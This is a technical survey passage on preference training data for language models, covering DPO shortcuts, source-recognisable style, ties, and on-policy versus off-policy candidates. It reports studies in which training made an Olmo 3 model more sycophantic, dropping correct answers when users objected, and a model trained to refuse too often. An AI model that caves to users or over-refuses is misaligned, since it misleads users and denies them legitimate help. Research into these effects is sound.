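*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for DPO, using a simplified policy in which the effects of features are added together. At the start of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for bullets in the example. A feature with no average difference can still gain weight if it correlates with real differences in quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since another 90,000 pairs from A and B would only make the estimate of the 2.2-point bonus more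 precise.

### How recognisable a source is

Classifiers can also identify models by habits subtler than using bullet points. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers picked the right source from several models at least 87.3% of the time, and they distinguished a Qwen base model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. Models from the same family can be harder to tell apart. A simple classifier in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified the right model family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6% of the time. Even when models only polish academic abstracts, *Beyond Via* (2026) reports accuracies of 80% to 90% for telling two models apart and about 60% for four.

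This makes base models a problematic source of unusual candidates. In the Olmo 3 experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reward model that learned only to recognise the source would score anything that reads like base model text 3.5 points lower. Incident reports written by the base model would get the same penalty as its gibberish. At $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training would divide the reports' relative probability by about a thousand.

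Existing reward models seem to respond to model identity. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favour text from the model family they were built on, and that those trained on Tülu preference data favour Tülu's responses more than those trained on another dataset do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 responses. They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. The test didn't hold quality constant, so some of these correlations may reflect real differences in quality between the models' typical text.

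### Six models and seven kinds of preference pair

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared what models learn from single-source and mixed-source pairs. They fine-tuned six models (two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) on general and safety examples. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in several ways and trained each model with DPO.

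In the single-source version, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the pooled versions, the reward model picked from the responses of the 6 models in the experiment, or of 11 models when GPT-4o and four larger open models were added. Direct pairing involved no judge. In two kinds of direct pairing, the chosen response always came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, and the rejected one always came from the model being trained. In a third kind, the winners were "human-chosen" responses, which are model responses that had won comparisons in existing datasets.

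With general prompts, the choice of method changed each model's average over five benchmarks by at most two percentage points. The paper's tables show no gain in general performance from multi-model data, although its abstract claims one. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. For one Mistral model, GPT-4o pairs gave a lower score than self-generated pairs on MMLU, a knowledge test (37% against 43%), but a higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (50% against 39%).

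Safety prompts produced large differences in attack success rate, where lower is better. This rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the worst possible score.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
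| Original dataset pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from 6 models | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| "Human-chosen" over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Direct pairing did worst for all six models. The advantage of self-generated pairs over pools is less certain. For three models, the 11-model pool came within three points of self-generated pairs, a difference that could be chance with only 100 requests. On a cruder keyword measure, the 11-model pool tied with self-generated pairs for one model and beat them for the other five.

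Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but two rows of the table suggest a narrower explanation. The original dataset pairs and the "human-chosen" pairs have the same winners but different losers. The average attack success rate was 26% with the dataset's own losers and 57% with the trained model's responses as losers. Replacing the losers meant that the trained model's own style lost every time. It also discarded the human comparison, and nobody checked whether the model's own response was the less safe one, so some of the labels may have been wrong.

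Two further observations point to a shortcut. With GPT-4o's responses as winners, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, while with self-generated pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap, but the scores for self-generated pairs overlapped. This easy separation is suspicious because the models learned the labels almost perfectly and were still unsafe. In other cases it could be harmless. If every chosen response refused a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a classifier could separate them for the right reason.

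Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the responses were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard-to-separate pairs may contain little information about safety, or even contradictory labels.

The experiment used only DPO and fairly small models, and the problem appeared only in safety. Wang and colleagues also did not measure how varied the trained models' responses were. Their results are therefore weak grounds for using only a model's own responses in creative writing, where the original problem is that those responses lack variety.

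### When one model writes every winner

Direct pairing has a precise mathematical consequence. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses $a$ and $b$ in random order, the odds that $C$ wrote $a$ and $R$ wrote $b$, rather than the other way round, are

$$\frac{p_C(a \mid x)\; p_R(b \mid x)}{p_C(b \mid x)\; p_R(a \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model fits these odds exactly when the reward is

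$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

So the best-fitting reward measures only how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write a response. If $R$ writes a fifth of its bear stories as incident reports and $C$ writes one in 10,000 that way, the incident-report form lowers a story's reward by about 7.6 points, however good the story is.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) use this result to explain why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO. In about half of the model's preference data, the preferred response always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Nearly all the rest comes from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the user objected to a correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 dropped it 12% of the time before DPO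 and 32% of the time after.

The large Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and DPO carried this difference over to the trained model. Training on only the pairs that the large model always won produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model always won, gave a rate of 0.6%. Training on only the judged pool raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

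A rater reading the pairs would not have noticed anything wrong. The chosen responses endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and the dataset contained no clear example of a model giving in to the user. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone increased the behaviour less than half as much as DPO did, so much of the effect came from the contrast between the two sources.

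Pairs in which one source always wins can also be useful for training if the sources differ mainly in skill, because that difference is what the developer wants the model to learn. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's response was always preferred to a 1.5-billion-parameter one's. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's data relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgments.

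But the model can go far beyond the difference between the responses in its training pairs. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

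### Letting every source win and lose

The most direct remedy is to make each source win about as often as it loses. In the bullet-point example, developers could keep all 1,000 of B's wins and a random 1,000 of A's. The bonus for bullets would then fall to zero, while the 1.4 points for apparent accuracy would remain, because accuracy still predicts the winner whichever model wrote the response. However, this would discard 8,000 judgments. Giving each of B's wins nine times the weight would keep all the data, but those 1,000 pairs would then account for half the total weight. Developers can waste fewer judgments by choosing sources of similar strength in the first place, as Chatbot Arena does for its rankings.

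Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tested a version of this remedy on factual questions. They trained a Llama model on a set of texts, then built 52,582 pairs in which a reference answer was always labeled as better than the model's own. An AI judge rated about two-thirds of the model's answers as factually correct, so those pairs differed only in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels on these pairs and halved their weight. This gave them about the same total weight as the remaining third, so the two groups' effects on style cancel at the start of training.

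| Training after the texts | Accuracy on questions about the texts |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| Ordinary DPO, best and worst settings | 56.5% and 52.8% |
| DPO with a correction for length | 57.3% |
| DPO with reversed labels on style-only pairs | 59.2% |

The gain is modest, and the best results of three runs with reversed labels varied by about 1.75 points around an average of 58.6%. A second test, on facts that change over time, showed a much larger effect. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and the reversed labels raised it to 98.2%. The method needs a judge who can tell when two answers are equally good apart from style, which is much harder with stories than with facts.

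Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, meaning pairs of equal quality that differ in the irrelevant features, and choosing the winner of each at random. If developers added 10,000 ties between bulleted and plain answers to the original 10,000 comparisons, bulleted answers would win 70% of the total instead of 90%. The bonus would fall from 2.2 points to 0.85. In one experiment, a language model learned to choose between hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby, were correlated with quality. It chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data but 64% of the time when the researchers reversed the correlation. With ties in the training data, accuracy on the reversed data rose to 87%, and accuracy on similar data didn't change.

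Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties on which an already trained model showed the strongest preference, since those reveal the most bias. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on a hotel task was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On a task where emojis were the false clue, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

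Human raters produce ties anyway, and instead of discarding them all, a developer could keep those between responses from different sources and label them at random. This is untested, because both tie studies used artificial pairs. It could also backfire if a tie is really a split between readers who love the incident reports and readers who can't follow them, because random labels would then teach the model that the form makes no difference to anyone.

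### Comparing within a source, and evening out length and format

If both responses come from the same source, its habits can't predict which one is preferred. But these pairs only help if they replace the pairs from different sources. Comparing two bulleted answers or two plain ones doesn't change the bonus for bullets, so adding 10,000 such pairs to the original comparisons would leave it at 2.2 points.

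The source also has to be able to produce the unusual response. Asking one model for contrasting answers suits this remedy well, although the prompt can itself act as a source. For example, if the default response usually wins in the first turns of Community Alignment, a reward model can learn to recognise default responses.

Evening out length and format is the most common remedy, but it only removes the clues that developers have thought of. Wang and colleagues tried it on their "human-chosen" pairs, where the attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes fixed the problem, so probably either the model was using some other clue or the labels were at fault. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, correcting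 for length produced a little over a third of the gain that came from reversing the labels.

Corrections can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalised long correct answers after their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length. They reduced this penalty by removing the part of the reward model's internal representation that tracked length, but they consider sensitivity to model style too complex for such a simple fix. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto other features that correlate with it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) simultaneously discourages reliance on several features, including length, variety of vocabulary and flattery.

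Putting responses in a uniform format can remove the features of unusual writing that the developer wants raters to see. The campground story depends on its dates, headings and clipped sentences, which would count as formatting in most answers.

### Checking the data before training

Developers can measure how much a shortcut would gain before they train anything. The simplest test ignores the text and gives each source a single score $s$, so that

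$$\Pr(\text{source } i \text{ beats source } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

They fit the scores on part of the data and predict the winners in the rest. If the sources' names alone predict 55% of the choices, a reward model can gain little accuracy by telling the sources apart. If they predict 90%, as in the bullet-point example, a reward model with 90% accuracy may have learned only to tell the sources apart.

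A second test is to train a simple classifier on the text of single responses, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether it can predict which ones won without seeing the responses they were compared with. High accuracy is a reason to examine the data further before rejecting it, because the classifier may have detected real quality. Running the classifier separately on each source's responses helps to show whether it relied on quality or source. If it can no longer tell winners from losers within a source, it was probably recognising the source.

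After training, the most informative figure is the reward model's accuracy on upsets, the pairs in which the usual loser won. The reward model that combined bullets with apparent accuracy was right on 90% of all pairs but wrong on every upset, because it never gave B's answer more than a 31% chance. An average over all pairs would not show this. A base model's incident reports beating a polished friendship story is also an upset, and it is the kind of comparison that a developer looking for unusual writing most needs the reward model to get right.

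## Candidates from the model being trained or from elsewhere

If developers take every candidate from the model they are training, a response's source can't predict whether raters will prefer it. These on-policy candidates also show raters the model's current mistakes. Suppose the model has begun to end half of its bear stories with a moral, and raters dislike morals. Half the time, one of two sampled stories will have a moral and the other won't, and the raters' choices will teach the model to drop the habit. Comparing two stories from other models, neither of which has a moral, wouldn't teach it this. Fresh samples also reveal the drift that Song and colleagues described, because any strange text that DPO has made more likely will turn up in the next batch.

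When all candidates come from the model being trained, raters see only what it already writes, which may almost never include incident reports. Other models and human writers can supply such reports far more often, but the model being trained may give that text such a low probability that training on it hardly changes what the model writes.

*P²-DPO* (2026) treats this second problem as an impossibility. It argues that DPO confines the trained policy to responses the reference model could produce, and that the gradient vanishes when the preferred response has almost no probability under the reference model. The first claim holds if that probability is exactly zero. The second is too strong, because the policy and the reference model are identical when training starts. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore 1 for every response, however improbable, and the pair has its full effect.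 The difficulty comes later, when a modest rise in log-probability has satisfied the loss but the text is still far too improbable for the model to write, as in the example of the human-written incident reports.

Some methods deliberately give less weight to pairs of responses that are unlike what the current policy writes. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes one such method, a version of DPO called weighted preference optimization, which makes training on a fixed dataset more like on-policy training. It would also reduce the influence of human-written incident reports that a developer included because they differ from what the model writes.

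In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise two early papers that favoured on-policy data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) traced DPO's weaknesses to the lack of fresh samples, and Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) concluded that methods with on-policy sampling generally work better in practice. In a more recent paper, *CroCo* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, since the Aya model improved on its own responses in 11 of 14 settings. However, responses good enough to improve a small model may be of little use to one three times its size.

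### When outside responses work better

Sun and colleagues found that the better source depends on the model. They trained three models with two rounds of DPO. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and each on-policy pair was two responses to an UltraFeedback prompt, sampled from the current policy. PairRM, a small model that predicts preferences, labelled every pair. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

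| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's as from its own. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on off-policy data and then on-policy data, but only 19.2% after two on-policy rounds. Phi-2 barely improved with any combination, and training on its own samples made it worse.

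Meta had already put Llama 3 through preference training, while the other two models, Zephyr and Phi-2, had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model writes few responses that the judge would rate highly, so its own responses rarely show what a good one looks like. Varied responses from other sources supply that information. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model writes good responses often enough to learn from comparing them, and the quality of the candidates matters more than their variety.

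To test whether the variety of the responses matters or only their origin, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third dataset, with both candidates in each pair sampled from Llama 3. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but they resemble on-policy data in other ways because one model wrote them all. In the first round, they raised Zephyr from 8.1% to 13.5%, almost the same as Zephyr's own responses did and well short of UltraFeedback's 20.8%, so coming from another model didn't help by itself. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback and 33.3% for Zephyr's own responses. Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's, winning 58.8% of comparisons even against the preferred response in each UltraFeedback pair. Their quality can explain much of the second-round gain, but not the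 4-point advantage of Zephyr's own responses.

The evidence that variety caused the first-round gain is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure the diversity of a pair as the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_1^i \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2^i \mid x)\Big).$$

A friendship story and a set of incident reports could have the same log-probability and count as identical, while two friendship stories of different lengths could count as very diverse. Larger differences in quality within the UltraFeedback pairs could also have produced some of the benefit that Sun and colleagues credit to diversity. Each of those pairs contained the response that GPT-4 had rated highest out of four and one of the other three chosen at random, whereas each on-policy pair was just two samples.

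### A test for choosing the source

To decide which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues start from an ideal source of candidates, $\pi_G$, which they define through the judge's preferences:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means $\pi_G$ writes each response with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Developers should use whichever source is closer to this ideal. Nobody can calculate the distance directly, so Sun and colleagues check how often each source ranks pairs of responses as the judge does. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's, so a source agrees with the judge exactly when its own response wins.

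To run the test, the developer takes two on-policy and two off-policy responses for each prompt and has the judge compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one, making four comparisons. If the off-policy responses win more than half of all comparisons, the model is in the first stage and should train on them. Otherwise it should train on its own responses. The test used 2,000 prompts and took an estimated 3.2% of the resources needed for one pass of DPO training.

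Llama 3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons before training, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's 23%, so the test correctly identified the better source for each. After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy data worked better from then on. The test failed once, for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its own responses won 58%, but off-policy data then raised its win rate by 8.5 points and on-policy data by only 5.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that the on-policy responses were worse, because they won only 46% in a separate check. That check used a different judge and compared them with stronger responses, the preferred one from each off-policy pair. The failure shows how much the test's result can depend on the judge and the responses compared.

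For a developer looking for unusual responses, the test has a more basic flaw because it measures only the average. Suppose a fifth of an outside source's output is excellent stories written as incident reports, which beat the policy's stories 90% of the time, and the rest is dull stories that win 30% of the time. The source wins 42% overall, so the test would rule it out. The ideal source would give the incident reports more weight, since $\pi_G$ gives equally good texts equal probability however rare they are in the policy's own writing.

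Two more models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, did better with off-policy data throughout, as the test predicted, although Pythia never reached a win rate of 3%. The pattern mostly held with SLiC-HF, another method of training on preference pairs. But a schedule that works with one training method can fail badly with another. Off-policy data followed by on-policy data was the best order for Zephyr under DPO, but it cut Llama 3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7% under SLiC-HF.

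### One response of each kind

Instead of switching between sources, developers can put one on-policy and one off-policy response in each pair. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt they collected four responses from the model itself, sampled at a high temperature, and four from a pool of other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored each response from 0 to 9. He and colleagues compared four mixing rates:

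| Mixing rate | Responses available | Possible pairs with one response of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy only | Four off-policy | None of 6 |
| Low | One on-policy, four off-policy | 4 of 10 |
| Half and half | One on-policy, set against each of four off-policy | 4 of 4 |
| On-policy only | Four on-policy | None of 6 |

Every version used four pairs per prompt with the same distribution of score gaps, so differences in the quality gap between paired responses can't explain the results. An even mix of on-policy and off-policy pairs did best. Its average over six benchmarks was 1.38 points higher than with off-policy pairs only and 2.56 points higher than with on-policy pairs only. Off-policy pairs therefore beat on-policy ones by 1.18 points, which fits Sun and colleagues' account, since the model had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

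The gain was smaller when He and colleagues added the mix to a dataset they had already improved in other ways. With 14,000 pairs selected for moderate score gaps and high quality, mixing raised the average from 43.96 to 44.61. But mixed pairs also let a rater compare the model's current output with an unusual response it would rarely produce, an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

The benefit depends on letting either response win. He and colleagues kept the same proportions but always made one kind of response the preferred one. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks.

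| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either kind can win | 29.4 |
| On-policy response always wins | 23.4 |
| Off-policy response always wins | 15.9 |

The last figure is below the model's average of 16.9 before any preference training. He and colleagues suggest that with fixed roles, the model learns to recognise superficial signs of its own writing. When its own responses always lose, DPO also keeps lowering the probability of what the model normally writes. The direct pairs in *More is Less*, which made models less safe, had the same arrangement. The fixed-role pairs matched high-scoring winners with low-scoring losers, so unusually large quality gaps may have added to the damage.

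Large score gaps did harm in another of the experiments. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave an average 1.29 points higher than pairs that differed by 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs that differed by 4 or more. Overall quality mattered even more. With the same distribution of gaps, pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs whose winner scored 6 or less.

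In research on reasoning, however, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) attributes gains outside the training domain to wider differences in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Large gaps also worked best in ActiveUltraFeedback. Wide gaps may work better for teaching skills than for teaching taste. A good friendship story and a good set of incident reports would make the kind of pair that He and colleagues recommend, but only if the scoring model rates both highly.

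### How fresh samples can improve coverage

A policy that has learned something about raters' preferences generates more responses they like, so its next candidates are more informative. Kim and colleagues, who proved the lower bound for fixed datasets, show how large this effect can be. In each round of their procedure, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new batch. The starting model remains the reference model throughout.

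Let $r_k$ be a guaranteed limit on the distance between the policy's parameters after $k$ rounds and those of the best policy. Without its constants and logarithmic factors, the main result is

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

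Kim and colleagues give $e^{2r}$ as a crude upper limit for $C(r)$. Suppose the starting model is at distance 3 and each round has 200 pairs. The guaranteed distances after each of the first four rounds are 1.42, 0.29, 0.095 and 0.078. If all 800 pairs are drawn from the starting model instead, the formula gives 0.71, and reaching 0.078 would take about 67,000 such pairs. The omitted constants are large, so real training would need many more pairs in both cases. The comparison shows only how much of the saving comes from sampling again.

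The saving disappears if the batches are too small. With 40 pairs per round, the formula takes the distance from 3 to 3.2, so it doesn't guarantee progress. It needs at least 45 pairs to do so. The first batch must therefore be large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage, as it would with a fixed dataset. If the starting model writes almost no incident reports, later rounds can build on the first ones raters see, but they don't make those first ones easier to obtain.

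The proof also rests on strong assumptions. The judge's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A fixed list of features must describe every response, whereas a real language model's internal features change during training. The policy may change the reference model's probabilities only through a weighted sum of these fixed features. The best policy must also have this form, and its responses must vary in every feature. Kim and colleagues point out that if the judge's labels differ from the true preferences, the policy will converge to the judge's preferences instead. If raters favour typical responses, on-policy rounds would therefore teach the policy typicality bias efficiently.

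Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model kept improving over five rounds, while one trained repeatedly on the first round's pairs peaked after one pass. Both sets of pairs came from the model being trained, so this experiment compares fresh samples with old ones and doesn't test outside sources. In a second experiment, on general chat, three on-policy rounds raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Training for three passes over fixed pairs instead raised it to 41.3%.

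Their theory also supports mixing sources. In a second procedure, half the data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the responses' features vary as widely as possible. With this mix, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. Developers can prepare the fixed half before training starts. They can't follow the procedure exactly, because it requires the features of every possible response, but a pool of deliberately different responses serves a similar purpose.

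### How repeated rounds can narrow the model

Coverage in this theory means coverage of what the best policy writes, given the judge's preferences. If raters penalise unusual stories, the best policy rarely writes them, so a policy can cover its output very well without ever showing raters an incident report. Repeated sampling then becomes less and less likely to correct the mistake. Suppose incident reports make up 1% of the bear stories and each round halves their share. Among 10,000 on-policy pairs, the number containing one incident report and one story of another kind falls from 198 to about 100 in the next round and about 50 in the round after.

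Whether the share keeps falling depends on the reference model. Many iterative methods replace it after each round with the policy they have just trained. Kim and colleagues show that, if each round finds the exact solution for the same reward, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{K}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original starting model. Running $K$ rounds has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and with enough rounds the policy writes only the response with the highest reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, the earlier estimate of typicality bias, 0.35 points, lowers the share of incident reports from 1% to 0.5% in one round and to 0.03% in five. With the original reference model and the same learned rewards, it would stay at 0.5%.

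An unusual kind of response can also become the most common if raters strongly prefer it. If incident reports have a learned advantage of 2 points, their share grows from 1% to 36% after one round and 97% after two, making friendship stories rare.

Kim and colleagues observed a decline with REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. Llama 3's win rate rose to 43.8% by the third round, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the accumulating reward was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. Llama 3 reached 44.5% after two on-policy rounds in Sun and colleagues' work, but they also reset the reference model at the start of each round, the kind of schedule that Kim and colleagues advise against.

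The win rates in these studies could reveal narrowing only if it also made individual answers worse. Most of them come from AlpacaEval 2, which takes one answer per prompt, so a model that writes the same excellent bear story every time scores as well as one that writes twenty different excellent stories. Sun, He, Kim and their colleagues also used models both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Their experiments are good evidence about which candidates raise a model judge's score, but they don't show which mixture would be most informative for human raters to compare, or how many kinds of story the trained models can still write.

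### Responses that a special prompt draws out

The line between on-policy and off-policy is less clear when a developer gets a response by adding instructions to the prompt. Suppose the developer asks the policy to write the bear story as a set of official documents, then stores the result as a response to the plain request for a bear story. The response came from the same weights, but it was sampled from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{instructions})$, while training changes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Under the strict definition, such a response is off-policy. The contrasting responses in Community Alignment would therefore be off-policy even for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that wrote them.

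These responses can still be much easier to learn than text by someone else. The instructions mainly affect how the story starts, and after the first incident report, the model can continue with a second without them. Suppose that under the plain prompt, the model gives each of the first ten tokens a log-probability of −6 and each of the other 290 a log-probability of −1. The whole story then has a log-probability of −350, compared with −300 for the model's typical friendship story and −900 for the human-written incident reports in the earlier example. In that example, raising the human text's log-probability by 50, to −850, was enough to satisfy the DPO loss. The same rise would bring the prompted story to −300, making it as likely as the model's typical story.

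*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, trained a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters to refuse unsafe requests. The team first paired human-written refusals, as the preferred responses, with the model's own answers. The model gave the human refusals very low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The team then used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to get the model to write the refusals itself. Training on those taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects.

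Refusals are short and follow a pattern, so the result may not carry over fully to fiction. Prompting also can't elicit an idea that the model is unable to produce. But when the model can write in an unusual form and doesn't by default, prompting it to do so produces candidates that have some of the variety of off-policy ones and that the model can learn to write unprompted.

### What recent training recipes do

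Published recipes have moved between candidates from the model being trained and candidates from elsewhere, without settling on either. He and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 (2024) as an example of training on the model's own responses, and Tülu 3 (2024) added such responses to a pool from other models. Li and colleagues' report appeared in July 2026, though it compares its models mainly with others from 2023 and 2024. For writing tasks, their team sampled responses from models and paired them by their reward model scores. For requests with specific constraints, people built and labelled the pairs by hand.

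*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe that uses off-policy candidates first and on-policy ones afterwards. For the Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, the preference stage uses 200,000 prompts, and the large Qwen model's response is always the winner and the small one's the loser. The developers wanted a more varied pool, but few open models showed their reasoning at the time. They found that supervised fine-tuning on the large Qwen model's responses made their model worse, while DPO on the same responses improved it when each was paired with a much weaker one.

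This arrangement fixes which source wins, as did the experiments in which He and colleagues found damage, yet it raised most benchmark scores. One likely reason is that neither Qwen model is the one being trained, so DPO doesn't systematically make the policy's own way of writing less likely. The rule that the larger model wins is also fairly accurate for general tasks. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs from two smaller Qwen models, its verdicts matched the rule 80.5% of the time. In the remaining fifth or so, GPT-4o judged the smaller model's response to be no worse, but training would still treat it as the loser.

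Using several pairs of generator models instead of one seems to make little difference to general ability. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.79 points across seven benchmarks with several pairs, compared with 0.55 points for the average single pair. Using several pairs gave better results on some benchmarks and worse results on others, and none of the seven measures creative writing.

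For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, the Olmo developers added judged pairs of responses from a pool of models. Their first attempt used a better judge and newer models than earlier recipes, but it did not improve results and even made them worse. The final dataset combined judged pairs with pairs that matched a large model's response against a small model's, and the two kinds had complementary benefits.

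Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes all the responses. Automatic checks score mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a Qwen model scores open-ended chat. Reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, which resembles the order that suited Zephyr. But the on-policy stage didn't improve everything, as these scores for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show:

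| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The developers also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, because it restricted the policy's updates and training remained stable without it. In theory, this removes the incentive for the policy to produce anything except its highest-scoring responses. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Instruct version lost much more diversity during the earlier DPO stage, whose candidates all came from other models, than during reinforcement learning.
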